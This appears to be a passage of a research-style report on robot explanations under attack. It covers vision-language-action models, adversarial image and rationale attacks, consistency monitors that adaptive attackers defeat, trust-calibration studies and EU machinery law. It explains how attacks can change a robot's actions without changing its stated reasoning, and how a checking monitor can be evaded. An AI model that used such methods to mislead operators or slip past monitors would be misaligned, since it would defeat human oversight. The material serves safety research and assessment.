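*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, from Trinh's group at the University of Melbourne, tested whether reasoning before acting makes a robot harder to mislead. It compared three VLAs in simulation. DeepThinkVLA reasons in text, OpenVLA-OFT does not reason before acting, and RD-VLA repeats an internal calculation 12 times without producing text. In the strongest attack, the adversary knew the network's weights and could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255.

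| Model | Type of reasoning | No attack | Random sensor noise | Attack on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA | Text | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| RD-VLA | Internal, no text | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

DeepThinkVLA did best under this attack, but the comparison does not show that its text was the reason. The three models also differ in size, visual encoder and how they produce movements, and only one model represents each type of reasoning. Under a simpler attack of the same size, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 83.5% of the time and DeepThinkVLA 55.8%.

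Switching off the rationale within a single model is a fairer test. Under random sensor noise, DeepThinkVLA succeeded only 1.5 percentage points more often with its rationale than without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The team's analysis suggests that any true effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction. The model had not been trained to work without a rationale, so the test was more likely to overstate the rationale's benefit than to understate it. The test covered only random noise, so the rationale might still help or harm the robot under a deliberate attack.

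This result and the object swaps suggest that a rationale can mislead a robot that does not need it. With a correct instruction, DeepThinkVLA works about as well without a rationale, but a rationale that names the wrong object lowers its success by about 20 points on tasks where language sets the goal. An adversary able to alter the rationale inside the robot's computer could exploit this without tampering with the camera or the operator's instruction. Trinh and colleagues point out that common safeguards, such as filtering instructions or asking the operator to confirm them, do not check this internal text.

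An adversary can also affect a rationale through the camera. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *TRAP* that a manipulated scene can redirect a VLA's stated reasoning and its actions together. The robot's actions would then match the reasoning on its screen, and an operator might assume that someone had changed its task. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that a manipulated image can make a VLA's action unsafe without changing a word of its rationale.

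An attack can change a robot's movement without changing its stated reason, because many different internal states can produce the same sentence but different movements. In the simplified robot with one internal number, s, if an attack lowers s from 0.7 to 0.55, the robot no longer stops, but the screen still shows "carton ahead".

### Automatic consistency checks

The Melbourne group tested a program that checks DeepThinkVLA's stated reasoning for contradictions. They call it a plan-action check, but it compares the plan with the operator's instruction rather than the robot's actions. It relies mostly on whether the plan and the instruction name the same object. The check detected swapped object names with an AUROC of 0.996, but this fell to 0.493, no better than guessing, when the attacker knew how the check worked.

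In live simulated runs, the check raised an alarm in 98.9% of the simple attacks but only 5.5% of the adaptive ones. It also raised an alarm in 6.3% of runs without an attack, so an alarm did not help the operator detect adaptive attacks. Both kinds of attack lowered task success by about 8 points. A check that compares the meaning of whole sentences might work better, but it would also need testing against an attacker who knows how it works.

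Comparing the rationale with the movements can miss an attack on the camera image, because both come from the same altered image and can change together and still match. The joint-sensor check described earlier avoids this problem by using a source other than the camera.

The group also combined the check with a detector for unusual movements, but the combination never raised task success under the image attack. It could not have, because they counted every run with an alarm as a failure. Stopping a robot can prevent an accident without completing the task, so a fairer measure would also count the harmful actions the monitor prevented.

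### Choosing actions that match the rationale

Wu and colleagues use the rationale to choose between possible actions. They noticed that their model's plans were usually correct but that its movements did not always carry them out. The robot might plan to pick up the soup and then reach for the cream cheese. Their method, SEAL, works in three steps:

1. The VLA proposes up to ten sequences of movements for the next step of its plan.
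2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

In simulation, SEAL raised success on familiar tasks by 8%, to between 94% and 97% depending on the training data. On new combinations of familiar tasks, such as putting two objects the robot had only handled separately into a basket, it improved on earlier methods by up to 15%. When the researchers changed the background and camera position, success fell to 45%, but that was still over 17% better than the next best method.

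These gains do not show that the original movements came from the plan, and SEAL is useful because they often did not. But the selection step makes the plan a cause of what the robot does, since a different plan could lead GPT-4o to approve a different sequence. Developers can therefore make a rationale more faithful without changing the network that generates it.

SEAL's predictions came from copies of the same simulator the robot was working in, so they were much more accurate than predictions about a real kitchen would be. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged the result, especially when one object hid another. Like the learned checkers described earlier, SEAL takes extra time and can only choose among the VLA's own proposals.

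SEAL also assumes that the plan is right. If a forged image led the VLA to plan to pick up the bleach, SEAL would help the robot carry out that plan. Wu and colleagues did not test SEAL against an adversary. It might protect against an attack that changes the robot's movements but not its plan, if the simulator started from the true scene. A simulator that built its scene from a forged image would predict the wrong results.

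### What operators can still use a rationale for

A rationale can reveal a mistake even if it did not cause the action. If the screen shows "the aisle is clear" and the operator can see a carton, the network has made an error in processing the scene. The robot's movements may depend on the same error, so the operator has good reason to stop it. A correct rationale does not guarantee safe movement, since the robot may display "carton ahead" and still not brake. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when the text contradicts the plan, but agreement between them should not be enough to let the robot move. The braking rule described earlier does not use the text, so a misleading rationale cannot switch it off.

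People can also correct a robot by editing its rationale, if tests on that model show that its movements follow the text. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rewriting a robot's rationale once per task, using human feedback, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. An adversary who could edit the rationale could also misdirect the robot, so developers would have to control who can edit it and record every change. If a model's movements don't follow the text, letting operators edit it would do more harm than good, because they might believe they had corrected the robot when they hadn't.

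After an accident, a saved rationale gives investigators a hypothesis to test. Suppose the log shows "stopping for the carton" just before the robot was hit from behind, and the recorded image shows both a carton and a piece of tape. The investigators can rerun the policy with the carton edited out of the image, then with the tape edited out, and then with the original image but different text. If only removing the tape makes the robot drive on, the rationale was wrong about the cause.

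## Do explanations lead operators to trust the right decisions?

A faithful explanation may not help an operator judge the robot. To be useful, it has to make the operator more likely to accept the robot's right decisions or less likely to accept its wrong ones. Researchers test this with experiments on people, and the results vary widely. Explanations seem to help mainly when they give people an easy way to check the decision.

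### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behavior. An operator may let a robot they distrust keep running because another robot needs attention, or take over from one they trust because that is quicker.

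Relying on automation too much or too little causes problems. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

Lee and See describe well-placed trust with three terms. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, so an operator who rates their trust in every robot as 5 out of 7 has poor resolution even if 5 is right on average. Functional specificity is how well trust distinguishes between parts of the system, such as a sound distance sensor and a faulty camera. Resolution and specificity matter especially under attack, because an attack on a single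 sensor may suddenly make a robot unreliable.

### Measuring calibrated trust

The most direct measure compares two shares:

reliance when right = right decisions accepted ÷ all right decisions

reliance when wrong = wrong decisions accepted ÷ all wrong decisions

The second share measures over-reliance. An explanation improves calibration if it widens the gap between the two. Suppose the operator of the warehouse robots reviews 100 decisions, of which 90 are right, and a new explanation persuades them to accept almost everything:

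| Imaginary results | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct calls by the operator, out of 100 | 85 | 89 |
| Correct calls if an attack makes half the decisions wrong | 65 | 54 |

With the explanation, the operator would probably report more trust in the robot. They also make more correct calls, because agreeing with a robot that is usually right is a good strategy, but they become worse at spotting its errors. If an attack makes half the robot's decisions wrong and the operator accepts the same shares of right and wrong decisions as before, the explanation does harm. A test that used a reliable robot and counted only correct calls would not reveal this harm.

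Researchers can also ask people to predict what the robot will do next. The test should include situations where the robot errs, and scores should be compared with a baseline, because if the robot stops in 90% of cases, someone who always predicts "stop" will be right 90% of the time.

A third measure is how long an operator takes to notice a fault. This measure must include false alarms, because an operator who halts every robot immediately will catch every fault. Some faults develop too fast for anyone to catch. The warehouse robot in the earlier example had 0.8 seconds to decide to stop for the carton, which is too short for an operator to read an explanation and intervene. Explanations are more likely to help with slower decisions, such as whether to restart a stopped robot or take one out of service.

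Questionnaires are the easiest way to study this question, but they provide the weakest evidence. An increase in reported trust is an improvement if people had trusted the robot too little, but it is dangerous if they already trusted it enough or too much, and researchers can't tell which is true from the ratings alone.

### A scout robot with a faulty camera

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had people search a simulated town with a scout robot. Each person did three missions of eight buildings. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person chose whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal, but putting the gear on took about 30 seconds. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a camera that failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous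 building safe.

The analysis covered 140 people recruited online. Some received only the robot's verdict, while others also saw its confidence, such as "78% confident", or the findings of its chemical sensor, camera and microphone.

A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), reports largely the same data with an extra explanation that left out the microphone. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for decisions under uncertainty, which the robot used to reach its verdicts.) These are the results for the faulty robot:

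| Faulty robot | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Missions completed | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Correct decisions by the person | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Verdicts followed | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Right verdicts followed (estimate) | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong verdicts followed (estimate) | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

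The last two rows are estimates from the published averages. Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%, or one verdict in six. Because the person had only two options, following a wrong verdict was always a mistake and ignoring it was always correct. If b is the share of wrong verdicts that people followed, then:

share followed − share correct = ⅙ × (2b − 1)

For the group that saw only verdicts, the left side is 74.2% − 71.9%, or 2.3 percentage points, which makes b about 57%. The estimate is rough because it assumes the same error rate in every group, and failed missions may have changed the mix of buildings people faced.

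The estimates suggest that the three-sensor and confidence explanations greatly improved calibration, with people following more of the right verdicts and about half as many of the wrong ones. Because these changes partly cancel out, the overall share of verdicts followed doesn't reflect the improvement, and Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on it.

Reported trust is a misleading measure of how well a robot works. With confidence explanations, people rated their trust in the robot with a broken camera at 6.15 and in the perfect one at 6.18, so the ratings alone could not reveal the fault. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have raised trust in the faulty robot by making it more useful. This is reasonable, since a robot that reveals when it might be wrong is a better partner.

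In the first round of the study, people who saw the two-sensor explanation reported that they understood the robot's decisions better, but they did not perform significantly better. The explanation failed because it did not give them enough information to decide what to do. If the camera often misses gunmen, "no gunmen detected" is little help in judging whether to put on the gear. The microphone was a second source of evidence because it could pick up a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera had detected nobody.

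The comparison has weaknesses. The two-sensor explanation also included advice about the gear, but later versions omitted that advice. The team added the three-sensor and confidence groups in a second round. All 18 people excluded for incomplete data in the companion paper came from groups with explanations, so those who remained in these groups may have been more patient or attentive. The exclusions alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 52% and over 90% of missions.

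With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to trust, understanding or performance. That robot was always right, so people had no errors to catch, and the test shows little about whether they would be able to catch them.

### Explaining why a robot has stopped

Operators also need to know how to help a robot that has failed. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied this with a simulated robot that had to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, such as an object out of reach, an object hidden from view or a fault in its controller.

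The first study analysed data from 70 people without robotics training. Each person diagnosed six failures without help and then 12 more with or without an explanation, depending on their group. Some explanations named the failed action but not the reason, as in "Robot could not find the object." Others added the reason, that the object was hidden from view. Half of each kind also mentioned the last action the robot had completed.

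People who were told why an action failed improved significantly more at naming the cause than people who were told only which action failed or were told nothing. The difference between these three conditions accounts for about 17% of the variation in improvement, based on the statistics that Das and colleagues report. Explanations that combined the reason with the last completed action helped most, especially for internal faults, which people could not see in the pictures of the scene.

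In a second study of 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations for a new setting, an office. The type of explanation accounted for about 36% of the variation in how much people improved at naming the cause. The team concludes that the network's explanations worked as well as handwritten ones, but with only 12 to 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

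These results show that people can use a correct explanation to diagnose a failure, but not that they would reject a wrong one. In the first study, every explanation was true, so a participant who believed all of them would have done very well. The network that generated the explanations for the second study was less reliable, with versions of it averaging about 82% accuracy on office scenes. An operator who trusts an incorrect diagnosis may move the wrong object or restart an unsafe robot.

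### Evidence from outside robotics

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews many studies of decision aids in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When people and the AI are about equally accurate, explanations tend to make people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. When the AI is much more accurate, people may score higher with explanations because they agree with it more often, as in the imaginary warehouse results.

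Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. In one earlier study, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and checking the AI's list of ingredients was about as hard as making their own estimate. Neither explanation made checking much easier than doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

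The team tested this argument in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when the mazes were harder, but made no difference when they were easy. People accepted even fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to understand or when correct answers earned a larger payment. In the final study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was simpler.

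A simplified form of the argument is that checking is worthwhile when:

chance of an error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose the warehouse operator thinks one decision in 100 is wrong and would cause a collision that delays work by an hour. Checking a decision then saves 36 seconds on average, which justifies a five-second look at a second sensor reading but not a three-minute walk to the aisle. If an attack raises the chance of an error to one in four, checking saves 15 minutes on average, and the walk is well worth it. But the operator doesn't know the risk has changed, so they will probably go on checking as rarely as before.

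An explanation that is quick to read is not always useful. The two-sensor explanation for the scout robot took only seconds to read, but people gained nothing from it because it did not help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The three-sensor and confidence explanations were almost as quick to read and did help.

### Deliberately misleading explanations

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested explanations designed to mislead. The adversary controlled the wording of an explanation but could not change the question or the AI's answer. The study used written multiple-choice questions and did not involve robots.

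The 205 participants came from a US university and an online work platform. Each answered 40 questions in random order, with the AI's answer and a short explanation on the screen. The AI's answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. A language model wrote all the explanations, using 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main basis for each rating.

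Participants said they based about 65% of their trust ratings on the explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those ratings, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

This headline result slightly understates how well people spotted errors, because it excludes ratings they based on their own knowledge. Someone who knew an answer was wrong would probably have given that knowledge as the basis for their rating. In those excluded ratings, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, the gap was about 0.37 points, still small on a scale of 1 to 7.

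The effect depended strongly on the question:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by about 0.2 points. This seems to conflict with the maze studies, where explanations reduced over-reliance most on hard tasks. The results probably differ because the maze answers were easier to check. Anyone can test a suggested route by following it, but a person without medical training can't test a confident paragraph about medicine that way.

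The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional language generally did worse. The exact ranking of the 126 combinations is less reliable than this overall pattern, because each combination received only about 49 ratings for wrong answers, and some would rank at the top by chance.

Fan and colleagues describe people with high initial trust in AI as especially vulnerable, but whether the evidence supports this depends on the measure. This group rated wrong answers fairly highly, at 4.61 on average, but rated right answers 5.78, the largest gap of any trust group. In Lee and See's terms, its trust in wrong answers was poorly calibrated, but its resolution was better than that of the more sceptical groups. Participants aged 18 to 24, the youngest group, distinguished least between right and wrong answers, with a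 gap of only 0.14.

The study had no group that saw the AI's answers without explanations, so it can't show how much of the trust in wrong answers came from the explanations rather than from people's inability to judge the answers. It also measured reported trust, not whether people would have acted on the answers. The results are still a reason for caution about robots that display written reasons, because an operator who cannot see the aisle has to judge a sentence about it mostly by how plausible it sounds.

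### Screens that make checking easier

The scout robot results suggest showing operators the readings from separate sensors side by side. In an earlier example, interference made the warehouse robot's distance sensor report 6 metres instead of 1.8, and the screen accurately repeated the false reading as "distance 6 m, limit 2 m". If the screen also showed a camera estimate of 1.8 metres, the operator could spot the conflict in seconds and would know that one of the two sensors was wrong.

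A single confidence figure is quicker to read but, as Wang and colleagues point out, does not show which sensor has failed. They were also concerned that people who saw only this figure felt they understood how the robot made decisions. The figure was useful because the faulty camera's readings sometimes conflicted with those of the other sensors, which lowered the robot's confidence when it was wrong. An adversary who altered all the sensor readings so that they agreed could make the robot confident in a wrong decision, and both kinds of explanation would then reassure the operator.

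Designers can also make people think before they accept a decision, for example by imposing a short wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced reliance on wrong answers but also on right ones. In a warehouse, relying less on correct decisions would leave more robots idle needlessly.

Fan and colleagues propose that software check each number and citation in an explanation and mark it as verified or not, but they did not test this. A label such as "not confirmed by camera" could serve the same purpose in a robot's explanation, provided the check uses a source that the adversary has not altered.

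Warnings also take up the operator's time. If the warehouse robots' sensors disagree by chance on 1% of the 1,200 cartons they meet each day, the operator gets 12 warnings a day. If each warning shows the readings side by side, checking all 12 might take a minute. If each one requires a three-minute walk, checking them takes 36 minutes, and the operator may well start to ignore them.

None of these experiments had people supervise a robot under attack. The experiment with the scout robot's faulty camera comes closest, but the camera made the same kind of error in all three missions, so people could learn what to expect. The robot's other sensors also still worked. An adversary could instead wait until the operator trusted the robot and then attack only once.

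A similar experiment could begin attacks without warning in some missions. One group would see only the robot's decisions, another would also see explanations computed from the manipulated inputs, and a third would see those explanations along with a reading from an unaffected sensor. Researchers could compare how often each group followed right and wrong decisions, with and without an attack. If the second group did worse than the first during attacks, operators would be safer without those explanations whenever an attack is likely.

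## What evidence do laws and safety standards require?

A company must show that the warehouse robot is safe before selling it in the European Union. European law requires protection against tampering and records of some decisions. For some robots, it also requires explanations that operators can understand, but it does not require anyone to check that those explanations are true.

### The Machinery Regulation

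Robots sold in the EU currently have to meet the Machinery Directive of 2006. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace it on 20 January 2027. The Regulation covers most industrial and warehouse robots, but not cars, military machines or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. The manufacturer must assess the risks, design the robot to reduce them and keep a technical file as evidence. If a safety objective can't be met with the current state of the art, the design must come as close to it as possible.

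Two requirements deal with attacks. The first requires the manufacturer to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the robot to collect evidence of any change to its software. The weights of a network that performs a safety function are presumably critical data, so this requirement would cover flipped bits in them. But evidence of later changes would not reveal a backdoor already in the weights when the manufacturer installed them.

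A printed sign falls under the second requirement because it changes neither software nor data. This requirement is that control systems withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the risks. The Machinery Regulation does not list the foreseeable attempts. Researchers have published successful tests of printed signs, so a manufacturer whose robot can read text would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable.

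Some requirements apply only to autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their safety software must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The data may be used only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority gives reasons for asking, so this rule gives an injured worker no access. The rule also doesn't specify which data to record. Investigators would need the images, not just a log entry such as "obstacle detected, stop", to rerun the policy with the carton or the tape edited out. A robot running continuously and saving ten small grey images per second, at 10,000 bytes per image, would produce about 3 terabytes a year.

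These machines must also, where relevant, tell operators what they are going to do "and why" in a comprehensible way. This rule is in the section on ergonomics, which aims to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. If the robot stops for yellow tape and its screen shows "carton ahead", the message is comprehensible but wrong, and the rule does not explicitly require the robot to show the actual reason it stopped.

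The rules on remote supervision are stricter about accuracy. Where an autonomous mobile robot has a remote supervisor, the information the robot sends must give a "complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning, and must warn of dangerous situations. A screen that showed 6 metres when the carton was 1.8 metres away would probably fail this requirement. The supervisor may only stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position, so they could not use remote supervision to correct a VLA by editing its rationale.

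### When does a network need an outside assessment?

According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It must also assess such systems when they are built into a machine. In one available procedure, the body examines the technical file and a sample of the product, then issues a certificate that lasts up to five years.

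The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". If the term covers only networks that keep learning after sale, most robot policies would escape this assessment because their weights are fixed. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, from the testing company Intertek, favours a broader reading, in which a fixed network may still count if training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek (2025) adds that the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters, so the choice of reading matters a great deal. Intertek sells assessments and would benefit from the broader reading, but the narrow one would exempt many networks whose decisions are as hard to inspect as those of networks that keep learning.

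An official guide may settle the matter, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a Commission expert group endorsed the chapter on corruption on 5 November 2026. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions.

A manufacturer may be able to avoid the question by using the braking filter described earlier. If the filter keeps people safe and the network only chooses where to drive, the network arguably performs no safety function. The manufacturer would then have to justify a few lines of arithmetic and a distance sensor instead of millions of weights. This argument fails if the filter relies on a trained network to detect people.

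The technical file may have to include the source code or programming logic of safety software if an authority needs it to check compliance. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as understandable to humans, which a list of weights is not. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and data, and how the developers tested and validated the system. The law does not require a mathematical proof. For a learned safety function, this description and the test results would have to provide most of the evidence.

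### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets further duties for high-risk AI systems, but machinery manufacturers no longer have to follow most of them directly. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products that have their own rules. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. This table compares the two laws on the subjects most relevant to a robot under attack:

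| Subject | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | AI Act duties that the Commission must carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Data on safety-related decisions, available for one year | Article 12: automatic logs of events throughout the system's life |
| Explanation | What the robot is going to do and why, in a comprehensible form | Article 13: enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly |
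| Human oversight | A supervisor who can stop the robot or move it to safety | Article 14: people who can understand, override and stop the system, and who know they may rely on it too much |
| Attacks | Protection against corruption and foreseeable malicious attempts | Article 15: robustness, and measures against poisoned training data and manipulated inputs where appropriate |

The AI Act can still apply directly to robots for other reasons. If a robot uses AI for a purpose on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as evaluating workers, these duties apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that stayed on the original list, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

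EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, with this change, manufacturers will not in principle need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the whole machine. Until new machinery standards exist, a robot that meets the relevant AI Act standards will count as meeting the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

Trade unions object to the wait. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, by authors from the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to detect a person. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The article argues that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

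Their claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties is too strong for the four subjects in the table but fair for others, such as training data quality. The change also did not remove protections already in force, because the AI Act's duties for products were not due to apply until August 2027. But the forklift example points to a real gap, because even where the law requires a record of decisions, it reserves that record for the authorities.

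Under the Digital Omnibus, AI that only automates work or makes it more convenient does not perform a safety function. The definition of a safety component still includes components whose failure endangers people, so a network that steers a heavy robot among warehouse staff could count even if its maker describes it as automation.

### What the standards add

Laws set goals, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. If the EU recognises a standard for a particular law, a manufacturer who follows that standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until recognised ones exist, and to consider the state of science. By that measure, manufacturers should know about published attacks on robots. A standard on protection against corruption, prEN 50742, is still a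 draft, according to IBF Solutions.

The standards below are all published. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

| Standard | Subject | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, parts 1 and 2 | Safety of industrial robot arms and their installations, including cybersecurity where it affects safety | How to prove that a large learned policy is safe |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | How to choose and use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks | How large a perturbation a particular robot must withstand |
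| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Aims and methods for explaining machine-learning systems to different groups of people | Which explanation a particular robot must give |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems | How faithful an explanation must be when someone manipulates the inputs |

The warehouse robot has wheels and no arm, so its main standard would be ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, rather than ISO 10218. Both standards rely on ISO 13849-1, which sets out a general method for rating safety functions. One common rating, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the earlier formula, showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or 29 years for a dozen robots running day and night. Engineers therefore calculate the rating from the reliability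 of the parts and the design of the circuit. Like the tests, these calculations cover only faults that occur by chance, not attacks.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 applies to the proofs about single decisions described earlier. Its methods could help a manufacturer show that a stop decision has a certain decision radius, but the manufacturer would still have to explain why an adversary could not exceed it.

IEEE 7001 comes closest to covering the operator's questions. At one of its levels for users, a person can ask the system why it just did something and get an immediate answer. At the next, they can ask what it would do in a different situation, the kind of question that mattered most to people in Wachowiak's study. A robot could reach both levels and still give wrong answers during an attack.

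### The aviation comparison

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written much more detailed guidance on machine learning. The second issue of its concept paper, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team. A developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, then shows that the training and test data cover those conditions. The developer also checks how well the trained network handles new data and small changes, and whether it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. For the warehouse robot, checking the data's coverage would reveal whether the recordings included cartons lying flat.

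The guidance separates explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for the people using the system. Under it, developers should check that users' explanations are valid as well as clear and timely. A separate part covers security threats specific to AI. The guidance is not binding law. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications based on this work. The Digital Omnibus requires future EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

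### An assurance case for one stop

A manufacturer can bring all this evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The manufacturer divides the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with a proof, a test or other evidence. Writing the argument out makes gaps easier to find, because a reviewer can ask what would make each claim false.

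For the warehouse robot with its braking filter, the main claim could be that the robot always stops before it hits a carton, even if an adversary shifts its distance readings by up to 0.1 metres. These are some of the claims that engineers would need to examine:

| Claim | Evidence | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth and braking takes at most 0.6 metres, the filter stops the robot in time | A calculation for every distance and every command from the network | Proof |
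| 2. The robot brakes within 0.6 metres | Trials with full bins and on the most slippery floor allowed | Test |
| 3. Without an attack, the sensor detects every carton and its error is at most 0.1 metres | Trials with many cartons, including flat ones | Test |
| 4. An adversary cannot shift a reading by more than 0.1 metres | Analysis of access to the sensor, and attacks by testers who know the design | Test, but only in part |
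| 5. The robot is running the filter that the engineers checked | A comparison with the approved copy at every start | Test |
| 6. Operators restart the robot only when the aisle is clear | Trials with operators, with and without an attack | Test; an explanation may help the operator |
| 7. The network stops for cartons and not for tape | A saliency map, then trials with and without the tape | An explanation to suggest the fault, a test to confirm it |

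The main claim depends on claims 1 to 5. If engineers judge that each has at most a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, whether or not the errors are related. But the chance that claim 4 is false is hard to estimate, because an adversary will look for the one method that the testers missed. Claim 4 is the one that failed in the earlier example of the sensor that reported 6 metres.

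The main claim does not depend on claim 7, because the filter brakes regardless of what caused the network's output. Claim 7 is still worth checking, since a robot that responds to tape will stop in the wrong places and may fail in ways the filter doesn't cover. Explanations matter more for claim 6, because a false one could lead an operator to restart the robot while someone is standing in front of it.

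A formally proven reason could not support claim 3 or 4, because it covers only how the network responds to a sensor reading. Engineers would have no equivalent of claim 1 for a VLA without a filter.

### Explanations under attack

None of these laws or standards specifically requires a manufacturer to test explanations under attack. They cover explanations and attacks separately. The AI Act has different articles for transparency and robustness, and EASA's guidance has different parts for explanations and security.

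An assessor could still demand such a test by combining two requirements of the Machinery Regulation. A supervisor's information must be accurate, and control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts. If a forged image can make the screen show an empty aisle and lead the supervisor to restart the robot, the risk assessment should include that hazard. The manufacturer would then need evidence that the information stays accurate during foreseeable attacks, or that the robot stays safe when the information is wrong. This is an interpretation of the law, and a manufacturer could reply that the accuracy requirement covers the robot's position and movement but not the reasons for its decisions.

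The Commission could remove the doubt when it writes the new machinery requirements. It already has to carry over the AI Act's articles on transparency and robustness, and it could add that any reason shown to an operator for a safety-related decision must stay accurate under the attacks in the manufacturer's risk assessment.
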